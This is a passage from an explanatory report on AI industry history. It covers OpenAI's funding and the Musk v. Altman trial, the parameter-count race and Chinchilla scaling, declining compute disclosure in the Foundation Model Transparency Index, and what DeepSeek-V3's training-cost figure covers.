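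### The capped-profit company

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors. To justify this, OpenAI (2019) wrote in *OpenAI LP* that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power, and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

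Five days earlier, Altman had sent Musk a draft of the announcement containing the sentence "We haven't been able to raise that much money as a nonprofit". In the published version, this was replaced with the statement that no existing legal structure struck the right balance. Readers learned that OpenAI needed billions, but not that its appeal to donors had fallen short. Altman also told Musk in his cover note that investors understood they should never expect a profit, although the cap allowed them to earn up to 100 times their investment.

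Something other than the compute argument may have persuaded the first investors. Vinod Khosla, whose firm was one of them, told Fortune (2026) that he had seen Google and China's Baidu racing ahead and didn't want Chinese AI to dominate the West. He gave this account seven years after the investment, when it already looked like a great success.

Computing was central to the next deal. In July 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion, become its exclusive cloud provider and develop AI supercomputers with it. The investment was more than seven times what donors had given in four years. That October, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would probably need "more capital than any non-profit has ever raised", Fortune (2019) reported.

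### What the 2026 trial added

In his suit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. The case went to a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the exhibits showed how the founders had approached donors. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes an October 2015 email in which Altman suggested that Musk start with a $100 million commitment. Musk replied that he wanted to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. He had therefore already said that control mattered to him when he later offered to cover any shortfall, but the launch post mentioned no conditions.

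Brockman testified about an early email asking Marissa Mayer, then head of Yahoo, for a donation. The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reports that he listed Musk, Hoffman, Thiel and Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator as donors and said he was giving $100,000 himself. He never gave that sum. A prospective donor could easily take even this small pledge as a sign that the founders were risking their own money.

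Most of the testimony about what donors heard concerned OpenAI's legal form. According to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print'* (2026), Musk said that he knew of early talks about a for-profit company but that Altman had reassured him OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The Verge's *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle* quotes him as saying that he then donated over $10 million more. In notes from November 2017, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because it would turn out to be a lie if they set up a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI replies that they never accepted the terms Musk wanted and so never deceived him.

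On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed his claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Fortune, 2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form, so they never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026).

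### Fundraising device or sincere forecast?

Musk chose the $1 billion figure for the pledge because of how it would sound, and he said so. He may still have meant to honor the pledge. He was rich enough, he wrote privately that it was real, and he stopped his quarterly payments only when the founders were fighting over control.

The forecast of billions a year looks more sincere. Sutskever gave technical reasons for it in private, to a donor who was already paying. The founders also kept to the $10 billion figure even though Musk told them it would scare donors away. But the figure supported the case for a for-profit company in which the founders would own shares. One proposal from September 2017 gave Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about 11 percent each and Musk 51 percent. That month Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial returns had been driving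 their decisions in the negotiations.

OpenAI's later spending seems to match the forecast. Denain and Wu estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that its compute spending is growing threefold a year. But OpenAI was predicting its own spending, and it could make the prediction come true by persuading investors to pay. The spending is therefore good evidence that the founders meant what they said, but weaker evidence that they were right about what AGI would require.

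Sutskever's other predictions are a better test of his judgment, because OpenAI couldn't fulfill them by raising money alone. In July 2017 he expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved" and AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem. Neither happened by July 2020. His ceiling of $10 billion in hardware for AGI also looks low beside OpenAI's later spending and data center plans. He would hardly have set it so low if he had been inflating OpenAI's needs to get more money from Musk, though a low total may also have made the goal seem within a donor's reach.

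## The race for the largest parameter count, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, ten months after Microsoft's investment, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gave its size as 175 billion parameters, "10x more than any previous non-sparse language model". "Non-sparse" excludes mixture-of-experts models, so OpenAI was claiming a record only among dense ones. Over the next two years other laboratories announced larger models, and the parameter count became the usual public measure of progress.

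| Model | Announced | Developer | Parameters | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion | Dense |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | Google | 1.6 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1.75 trillion | Mixture of experts |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | Nvidia and Microsoft | 530 billion | Dense |
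| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion | Dense |
| PaLM | April 2022 | Google | 540 billion | Dense |

### Why researchers counted parameters

Brown and colleagues described the recent history of language models as a series of rising parameter counts, from 100 million to 17 billion. They then trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their chart of average accuracy on 42 tests against model size showed that larger models did better. They warned that the chart was not "a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", but *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) adapted it to show a wider audience the effect of scale.

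The focus on parameter count had a scientific basis. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times more text, and most laboratories did increase size much faster than text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists 300 billion training tokens each for GPT-3 and Gopher, and 270 billion for Megatron-Turing NLG. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Parameter count was therefore a fair shorthand for the training compute of these models, since dense models trained on similar amounts of text rank in the same order by either measure.

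Many researchers also expected models to keep improving as they grew larger. At a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant said that the growth of capabilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics".

Popular accounts tended to ignore the difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models. KDnuggets' *Five Key Facts About Wu Dao 2.0* (2021) presented GPT-3, Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 as successive leaders in a single race. Even the figures for the record holders varied between sources. Most reports gave Switch Transformer 1.6 trillion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues give it 1.7 trillion, which would cut Wu Dao's lead from 150 billion parameters to 50 billion.

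### Wu Dao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit founded in 2018. Its sponsors are China's Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's government and Party committee, according to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023). BAAI presented its Wu Dao 2.0 model at its annual conference on June 1, 2021, and called it "the world's largest ever", according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021). BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, told the audience that the way to artificial general intelligence was "big models and big computer".

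Journalists mostly compared Wu Dao's parameter count with GPT-3's. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* reported that Wu Dao was ten times larger and could seemingly do everything GPT-3 could. Feng's *US-China tech war*, in the South China Morning Post, called it the world's most sophisticated language model and said that models with more parameters are generally more sophisticated. Tom's Hardware's *China Says WuDao 2.0 AI Is an Even Better Conversationalist than OpenAI* picked up the Post's story and inferred from the counts alone that Wu Dao was "likely better". The Next Web's *China's 'Wu Dao' AI is 10X bigger than GPT-3* (2021) was more careful, noting that details of the training were scarce and that a direct comparison with GPT-3 was impossible.

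These reports compared Wu Dao's total parameter count with that of a dense model, although Wu Dao was a mixture-of-experts model that used only a small fraction of its parameters on each token. *GLM-130B*, a 2022 post by Tsinghua University's KEG research group, which worked on Wu Dao, says the team started with a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters and added 480 experts to reach 1.75 trillion.

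Those numbers allow a rough estimate of the active parameters. Suppose each expert is the same size, e, as the part of the dense model that the experts replaced, and the rest of the model has size s. Then:

s + e = 4.8 billion

s + 480e = 1,750 billion

Wu Dao had an estimated 3.6 billion parameters in each expert and about 1.2 billion more that it used on every token. If it sent each token to one expert, it used 4.8 billion parameters per token; if it sent each token to two, it used about 8.4 billion. Wu Dao had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3 but, on this estimate, used 21 to 36 times fewer on each token. The experts not used on a given token may still have improved the model, but Tsinghua KEG acknowledges that mixture-of-experts models do worse than dense models of the same total size.

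BAAI was open about Wu Dao's design, and Du's launch report describes the mixture-of-experts software. But the developers also encouraged comparison with GPT-3. According to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, they pointed out that Wu Dao had ten times as many parameters.

Outsiders could check little of this afterward. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the 1.75-trillion-parameter model, and they concluded that Wu Dao 2.0 was really a series of models. The models with published papers were much smaller. The text model had 11 billion parameters in its dense version and 198 billion in its mixture-of-experts version, and the image generator, CogView, had 4 billion. In one of the launch's most impressive results, BAAI reported that CogView outperformed OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, which had about three times as many parameters (13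 billion, by Du's figure).

In a podcast interview reproduced in *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022), Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, said the team hadn't compared Wu Dao with GPT-3 because it couldn't get access to OpenAI's model. The public couldn't try the largest Wu Dao model either, because BAAI found it too expensive to host, though Chinese partner companies copied it onto hard disks. When the interviewer asked how meaningful the parameter count was, Tang talked about CogView's test results instead.

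Tang also said that in June 2021 the team had trained a model with 100 trillion parameters, the number later rumored for GPT-4. The team had stopped before the model finished learning. "We just proved that we have the ability to do that," Tang said. A parameter exists as soon as an engineer sets aside memory for it, so the parameter count of a barely trained model is better evidence of the computer's capacity than of the model's ability.

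### What the announcers gained

Du wrote that the big numbers attracted attention to both BAAI and OpenAI, which helped them with hiring and business development. BAAI also had national prestige to gain. The state-run Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) presented Wu Dao as a sign of China's ambition to lead the world in AI. Ding and Xiao quote a BAAI expert who called developing such models "an arms race in AI". A laboratory that depends on public money also has a reason to want a record that officials can easily understand.

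There is no evidence that the record brought BAAI more state funding, and it didn't guarantee the same researchers computing power for their next project, an openly available dense model, GLM-130B. Tsinghua KEG recalls that no organization would sponsor such a large project and let the team give the result away. The group started the main training run in May 2022, after receiving computing power from Zhipu.AI (now Z.ai), a start-up that Tang's team had created.

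Companies that sell hardware or cloud computing had a different reason to announce large models. Megatron-Turing NLG was an advertisement for what customers could do with Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud. Huawei advertised more explicitly. It trained its 207-billion-parameter PanGu-α on its own Ascend chips and emphasized that it had used domestic hardware and software. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but Ding and Xiao report that Huawei stopped training it after 40 billion tokens, having used about 22 percent as much compute. The short run was enough to show that Huawei's chips could handle a model of that size, but not that the model performed well.

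Alibaba, which also sells cloud computing, went furthest in raising parameter counts without a matching increase in compute. In October 2021 it described M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters, trained for ten days on 512 Nvidia V100 chips. At the V100's top speed of about 125 trillion operations per second, those chips could have performed at most 5.5 × 10²² operations in that time. M6-10T therefore had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used less than a fifth of the compute. Alibaba was open about this, since its paper was about training extremely large models with modest resources.

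### What the announcements left out

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) objected in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* that developers' descriptions of large language models stressed only test results and record parameter counts, and often ignored training time, energy use and the cost of compute. In their view, this exaggerated the models' contribution and hid the resources it required. They also pointed out that standard tests don't measure efficiency, so a model that gains 0.5 percentage points after a month of computing ranks above one that gains 0.45 points after a week.

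The GPT-3 paper was a poor choice for their main example. It includes a section on energy use and an appendix on the total compute used to train its models, though they said it gave no details of training time or compute costs. Ding and Xiao's survey of 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 offers better support. Its table gives parameter counts for 24 of the models but training compute for only 17. Some developers discussed energy, often to promote a more efficient method. Inspur, a server maker, mentioned the high energy use of training models like GPT-3 and said it had changed its own model's design and training to reduce emissions.

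### Chinchilla

In March 2022 DeepMind published an experiment that challenged the reasoning behind the race. Hoffmann and colleagues asked how a developer with a fixed amount of compute should divide it between parameters and training tokens. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and analyzed the results in three ways. One was to fit a formula for prediction error, L:

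L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the error that even an ideal model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters, N, grows, and the third shrinks as the number of tokens, D, grows. A developer that keeps D at 300 billion can't reduce the third term by adding parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues found with all three methods that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so a developer with ten times more compute should increase each by a factor of about 3.2. They attributed the earlier advice partly to a flaw in Kaplan and colleagues' training setup. Developers gradually reduce the size of the adjustments to the parameters during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of reductions for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

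The new rule implied that Gopher was about four times too large for its compute. DeepMind tested this by training a smaller model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |

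The formula makes Chinchilla's compute look 17 percent higher, but DeepMind's own figure for Gopher, 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, is very close to Chinchilla's.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a large range of tasks, and its smaller size made it cheaper to run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, it averaged 67.5 percent, more than seven points above Gopher.

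This result made parameter count hard to defend as a measure of quality even among dense models, because Chinchilla was the smallest of these four and performed best. Compute was an imperfect measure too, since Megatron-Turing NLG performed worse than Chinchilla despite using about 46 percent more training compute by the 6ND formula.

Parameter count also became a worse guide to spending. Lohn estimates that a trillion-parameter dense model would have cost about $25 million to train under the old approach and $650 million under Chinchilla's. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter isn't a measure of quality either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is best only for minimizing error with a fixed training budget. Developers now train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because small models are cheaper to run.

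Google announced PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, days after the Chinchilla paper, but it had presumably chosen the model's size much earlier. Ding and Xiao write that the race for larger models then eased. Tsinghua KEG cited Chinchilla in 2022 when it acknowledged that GLM-130B needed about ten times more training text. BAAI's next generation, Wu Dao 3.0, included chat models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters, according to *China's LLMs Open Up*. Trillion-parameter announcements became common again only later, notably in Elon Musk's statements about his company's Grok models.

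## GPT-4 and the decline of disclosure since 2023

From August 2021 to early 2023, while these laboratories were competing over size, bloggers and social media users claimed that OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters, the largest count in circulation for any model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its size. Google withheld the size of its next large model two months later, and by 2025 most developers of leading closed models were publishing neither parameter counts nor training compute.

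### The 100-trillion-parameter rumor

The claim that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters came from Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, a start-up that makes unusually large AI chips. In August 2021 he told Wired that he understood, "from talking to OpenAI", that the model would be about that size and wouldn't be ready for several years. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, an essay by a blogger who helped spread the claim, quotes him.

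Feldman had a product to sell. That same month, Cerebras announced that customers could link 192 of its computers to run models of up to 120 trillion parameters, as VentureBeat (2021) reported. In the announcement, he said the industry was already moving past one-trillion-parameter models. A machine that can run a model with 120 trillion parameters looks much more useful if the best-known AI laboratory is planning one with 100 trillion. He may still have accurately repeated what someone at OpenAI told him. The Algorithmic Bridge suggests that he could have been describing a later model, since GPT-4 came out only 19 months after the interview.

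A dense model of that size would have been far too large to train at the time. Training it on just the 300 billion tokens used for GPT-3 would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the compute used for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out in 2024. Training it on Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter would have taken about 30,000 times Llama's compute. A mixture-of-experts model would have needed much less, but Feldman didn't mention the design in his remark.

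The claim became more definite as it spread. In September 2021 the blogger published an article headlined "GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters", which dropped Feldman's "about" and shortened his "several years" to "a few years". Altman denied the figure soon afterward at an online meetup, but asked the participants not to share what he said. The blogger reported the denial in April 2022 and later added a correction to the original article. The rumor still spread fastest after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, usually in posts with a picture of a tiny GPT-3 beside a gigantic GPT-4. Two of these posts had 5 million views in total. The blogger thinks people posted them because anything about ChatGPT attracted attention.

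In a January 2023 interview quoted by Futurism, Altman called the claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters "complete bullshit" and said he didn't know where such rumors came from. Sutskever posted a parody of the picture, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors*. Altman had good reason to lower expectations, because almost any model would have disappointed people expecting one 570 times the size of GPT-3. But he didn't give the correct number, so people kept guessing. Thompson's *GPT-4* (2023) quotes a Semafor report of 1 trillion parameters and lists 1.76 trillion. Neither figure came from OpenAI, but both are far below 100 trillion.

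### OpenAI's two reasons

OpenAI said in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it would give no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, training data or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". Three years earlier, the GPT-3 paper had given the parameter count in its abstract and the training compute in an appendix.

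OpenAI clearly had a compute figure for GPT-4, because the same report describes using one to forecast the model's performance before training finished. Its engineers fitted a curve to the results of smaller models, trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. They also predicted its score on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The report charts performance against compute on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1, so readers can see how many times less compute the smaller models used but can't work out the amount for any model.

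OpenAI was also willing to say that GPT-4 was bigger than its predecessor. Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the model's larger size and training dataset seemed to be part of the reason it was more accurate (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says...*). One would expect a vague, favorable statement like this from a speaker whose audience can't check the number.

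Sutskever told Kahn that OpenAI was secretive mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment" and the company didn't want rivals to replicate its work quickly. He expected safety to become an important reason later, when models could easily do great harm. The technical report had listed the two reasons side by side, but Sutskever gave more weight to competition.

He also said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI’s Open-Source Policy*. His early email to the other founders had already treated openness as temporary and useful for recruitment, so this may be less of a change of mind than it sounds. By 2023 OpenAI was famous and probably needed openness much less to recruit people.

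The competitive reason is more convincing than the safety reason for withholding figures about scale. GPT-4 outperformed other models on most of the tests in the report, and a rival that knew its parameter count and number of training tokens could have estimated the cost of catching up. The safety reason is stronger for training methods than for a parameter count, since nobody can learn how to build the model from that number. OpenAI said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on how to balance these concerns against the scientific value of openness. A company worried mainly about rivals could reasonably make such an offer, but OpenAI named no recipients and set no date in the report.

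Some researchers objected immediately. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI complained about the lack of information on training data, writing, "I think we can call it shut on 'Open' AI." The Verge, in an article excerpted on downes.ca, also reported a complaint that the secrecy made it harder for outsiders to develop safeguards.

### PaLM 2

In May 2023 Google announced PaLM 2, the successor to its 540-billion-parameter PaLM. The "PaLM 2 Technical Report" gave no parameter count or compute figure, saying only that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but used more training compute. Within a week, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens.

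| | PaLM (2022) | PaLM 2 (2023, leaked) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | 340 billion |
| Training tokens | 780 billion | 3.6 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The leaked figures agree with Google's description. Google may have withheld the parameter count because people who had learned to rank models by size would have seen the 37 percent drop as a step backward. That motive can't fully explain its silence, because Google also withheld the compute figure, which had nearly tripled and would have impressed the same people. A wish to keep information from rivals explains the silence better.

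### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in October 2023. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.) The index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point, covering what went into a company's main model, the model itself, and how people use it. A company earns one point for disclosing the compute used in the final training run and another for disclosing compute including research and development. To earn the point for basic model properties, it must give the model's size and architecture, among other things.

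The first Foundation Model Transparency Index covered ten companies, which scored 37 on average. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same indicators, and the average rose to 58. For the 2024 edition, the team asked companies to submit their own reports instead of searching for public information itself. Several companies revealed their training compute for the first time in these reports.

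*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, appeared in December 2025. Its 13 companies averaged 40.69. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89 percent of the time, then settled the remaining cases by discussion. Companies could respond before the scores became final.

| Company and model | 2024 score | 2025 score | Model information (out of 4) | Compute (out of 9) |
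|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 64 | 95 | 4 | 9 |
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 56 | 72 | 3 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 75 | 66 | 3 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 51 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 47 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 41 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 49 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | – | 32 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 60 | 31 | 3 | 2 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | – | 26 | 3 | 1 |
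| Mistral, Medium 3 | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | – | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for model information. Anthropic got one point, for naming any other models that Claude 4 derives from, so it also missed the point for disclosing a model's size.

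Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much compute they had used. Companies earned most of the other points for compute by naming their supplier. Wan and colleagues note that disclosure was poorest for the models that probably took the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates.

Meta's and Mistral's scores fell the most. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. The year before, Meta had described Llama 3.1 in great detail. Mistral's score partly reflects a change of model, since the team scored Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, in 2024 and the closed Medium 3 in 2025. Mistral lost every point it had earned for disclosing the data, compute and other resources behind its model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider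 in 2025.

### How far to trust the scores

The fall from 58 to 40.69 exaggerates how much individual companies changed. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of 55 to 49, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5 and pulled the overall figure down. The average for the nine would have fallen further if IBM and Writer had not improved a great deal. The other seven all declined, from an average of 54 to 39.

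The team also made the test harder. It wrote 55 new indicators, changed 36 and kept only nine unchanged. Meta lost a point for hardware because it reported 7.38 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips without saying how many chips it used. In 2024 it had earned that point by reporting 16,000 chips of an older type. GPU-hours are a better guide to training compute than the number of chips.

Scores depend heavily on whether a company cooperates. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the team approached submitted reports, compared with only seven of 23 in 2025. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic and Mistral, from public documents. These companies scored about half as much as those that wrote their own, partly because a company can reveal new information in its report. The difference was greatest for data, compute and other resources. On 59 percent of these indicators, only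 companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. Responding to the draft scores also raised the average by almost ten points.

Companies that refuse to take part may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that depend only on public material, such as terms of use and downloadable models. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is smaller than the gap in total scores, which suggests that the effort of writing a report explains much of the difference in total scores, but probably not all of it.

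A high score also doesn't mean that the disclosures are true, because the team checks whether a company has answered the question but has no access to its computers or accounts. For some indicators, a company earns the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Outsiders can sometimes estimate figures that a low-scoring company hasn't disclosed. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned no point for the compute used in their final training runs. But they published the amount of training data, and anyone could count their models' parameters, so the formula C ≈ 6ND gives a rough figure for pre-training compute.

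The two Stanford centers behind the Index have partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. Wan and colleagues disclose these ties and say that the partnerships didn't influence the results.

### What companies said about their silence

In earlier editions, companies often left questions blank if they didn't want to answer them. By 2025 some were giving reasons. Anthropic said on 27 of the 100 indicators that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged on 33 that it didn't publish the information.

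Google did so on 30 indicators and gave more specific reasons for some of them:

- Details of training data could help attackers who want to plant harmful material in it.
- Details of compute and architecture would reveal trade secrets and make reverse engineering easier.
- The industry has no standard way to report environmental effects.
- The total cost of a model is highly confidential business information.

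Google said that compute figures in FLOP, "along with parameters, could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". It said the risk was greater because the Index also asked about architecture and training data, and "bad actors" could combine the answers. Google endorsed a counting method developed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group it helped to found, so it wasn't claiming that it didn't know how to count its compute.

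Other companies declined to take part. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said its team was too busy, and a third argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell to businesses. The last argument is weak because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that had been relatively open, disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it reported that training its Jurassic-2 model took 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.2 trillion tokens, and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it published none of these figures for its new model, Jamba 1.6. In response to the Index's question about environmental effects, it referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programs. It had previously listed 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips, but now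 said only that it had used about 1,500 processors of three types, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google.

Wan and colleagues don't report why AI21 stopped publishing its compute. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is unlikely to be the reason if the new model was of similar scale, because 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP is 6 percent of that threshold.

### Is a compute figure a trade secret?

AI21's earlier figures support Google's argument. If Jurassic-2 was a dense model and AI21 counted only pre-training, dividing the compute by six times the number of tokens gives about 83 billion parameters. A developer that publishes any two of compute, tokens and parameters has effectively published the third, and rivals can then judge how efficient its methods are.

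The security part of Google's argument is weaker, since a compute total wouldn't help an attacker steal the model or bypass its safeguards. Google and Anthropic also earned the Index's point for describing how they protect their models from theft, a subject where one might expect them to be especially cautious about security.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can publish its compute, energy use and costs and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company prioritizes it. They acknowledge, however, that competition and copyright lawsuits discourage it.

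But IBM had much less to protect than Google or OpenAI. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about 500 times that total on R&D compute in 2024 alone. Writer's model was about as cheap as IBM's, at $7 million to $8 million. A competitor would learn little about the most advanced methods from IBM's figures. IBM also uses openness as a selling point, and advertises "enterprise-grade trust" to businesses that worry about pirated training data or biased outputs.

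Developers of open-weight models are a better comparison, because some of them compete much more directly with the leading closed models. DeepSeek and Moonshot have published total and active parameters, training tokens and detailed descriptions of their designs, which is the combination that worries Google. Openness helps companies with less established reputations attract users and researchers, and Google already has plenty of both. The leading closed developers may also have larger technical leads to protect, in which case the same disclosure would hurt them more.

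Meta's decline in disclosure between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain as protection of trade secrets. Llama 4's parameters were public, so rivals could study its architecture whether or not Meta published a technical report. But they couldn't learn its training methods or the composition of its data from the parameters, and Meta may have wanted to protect those. Wan and colleagues link such declines to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, but they quote no explanation from Meta.

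Company leaders continue to promise openness. In September 2026, Altman said that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on". In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) quotes both and asks them to start by disclosing training compute. She writes that a company can argue it needs time to set up public reporting of security incidents, but it already knows how much compute it used. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler, Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina (2026) argue that publication should be compulsory because the figures are needed to understand what drives AI progress.

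Companies still publish a good deal about other subjects. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) describes how Anthropic's reports on people who misuse its models help governments and security teams respond. It recommends deciding first who will use a disclosure and for what. A compute figure would mainly be used by researchers and policymakers, who could learn a lot from the total without knowing the model's size.

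Google's objection mostly concerns what rivals could learn from several figures together. A total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP fits Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, but it equally fits a model with 200 billion active parameters trained on about 32 trillion tokens. A rival might narrow the possibilities using the model's speed and price, but it would learn much less from the total than from all the answers the Index requests.

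## DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost

While leading American developers were withholding such figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameter counts, number of training tokens and training cost of DeepSeek-V3, which it released in December 2024. DeepSeek calculated the cost at $5.576 million. That figure is probably accurate for the narrow set of costs it covers, but a month later journalists and investors were treating it as the amount DeepSeek had spent to catch up with OpenAI.

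### What the figure covers

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million figure by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections between chips to comply with US export controls.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
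| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. The full run used 14.8 trillion tokens, so it lasted about 55 days.

The $5.576 million figure is an estimate of what the server time for training would have cost to rent. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that DeepSeek didn't rent the servers, so nobody paid this amount.

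DeepSeek stated the other main limit of the figure in the same paragraph as the total. It wrote that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and leave out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Someone who read only the abstract would have missed this, because DeepSeek wrote there that V3 needed just 2.788 million GPU-hours for its "full training".

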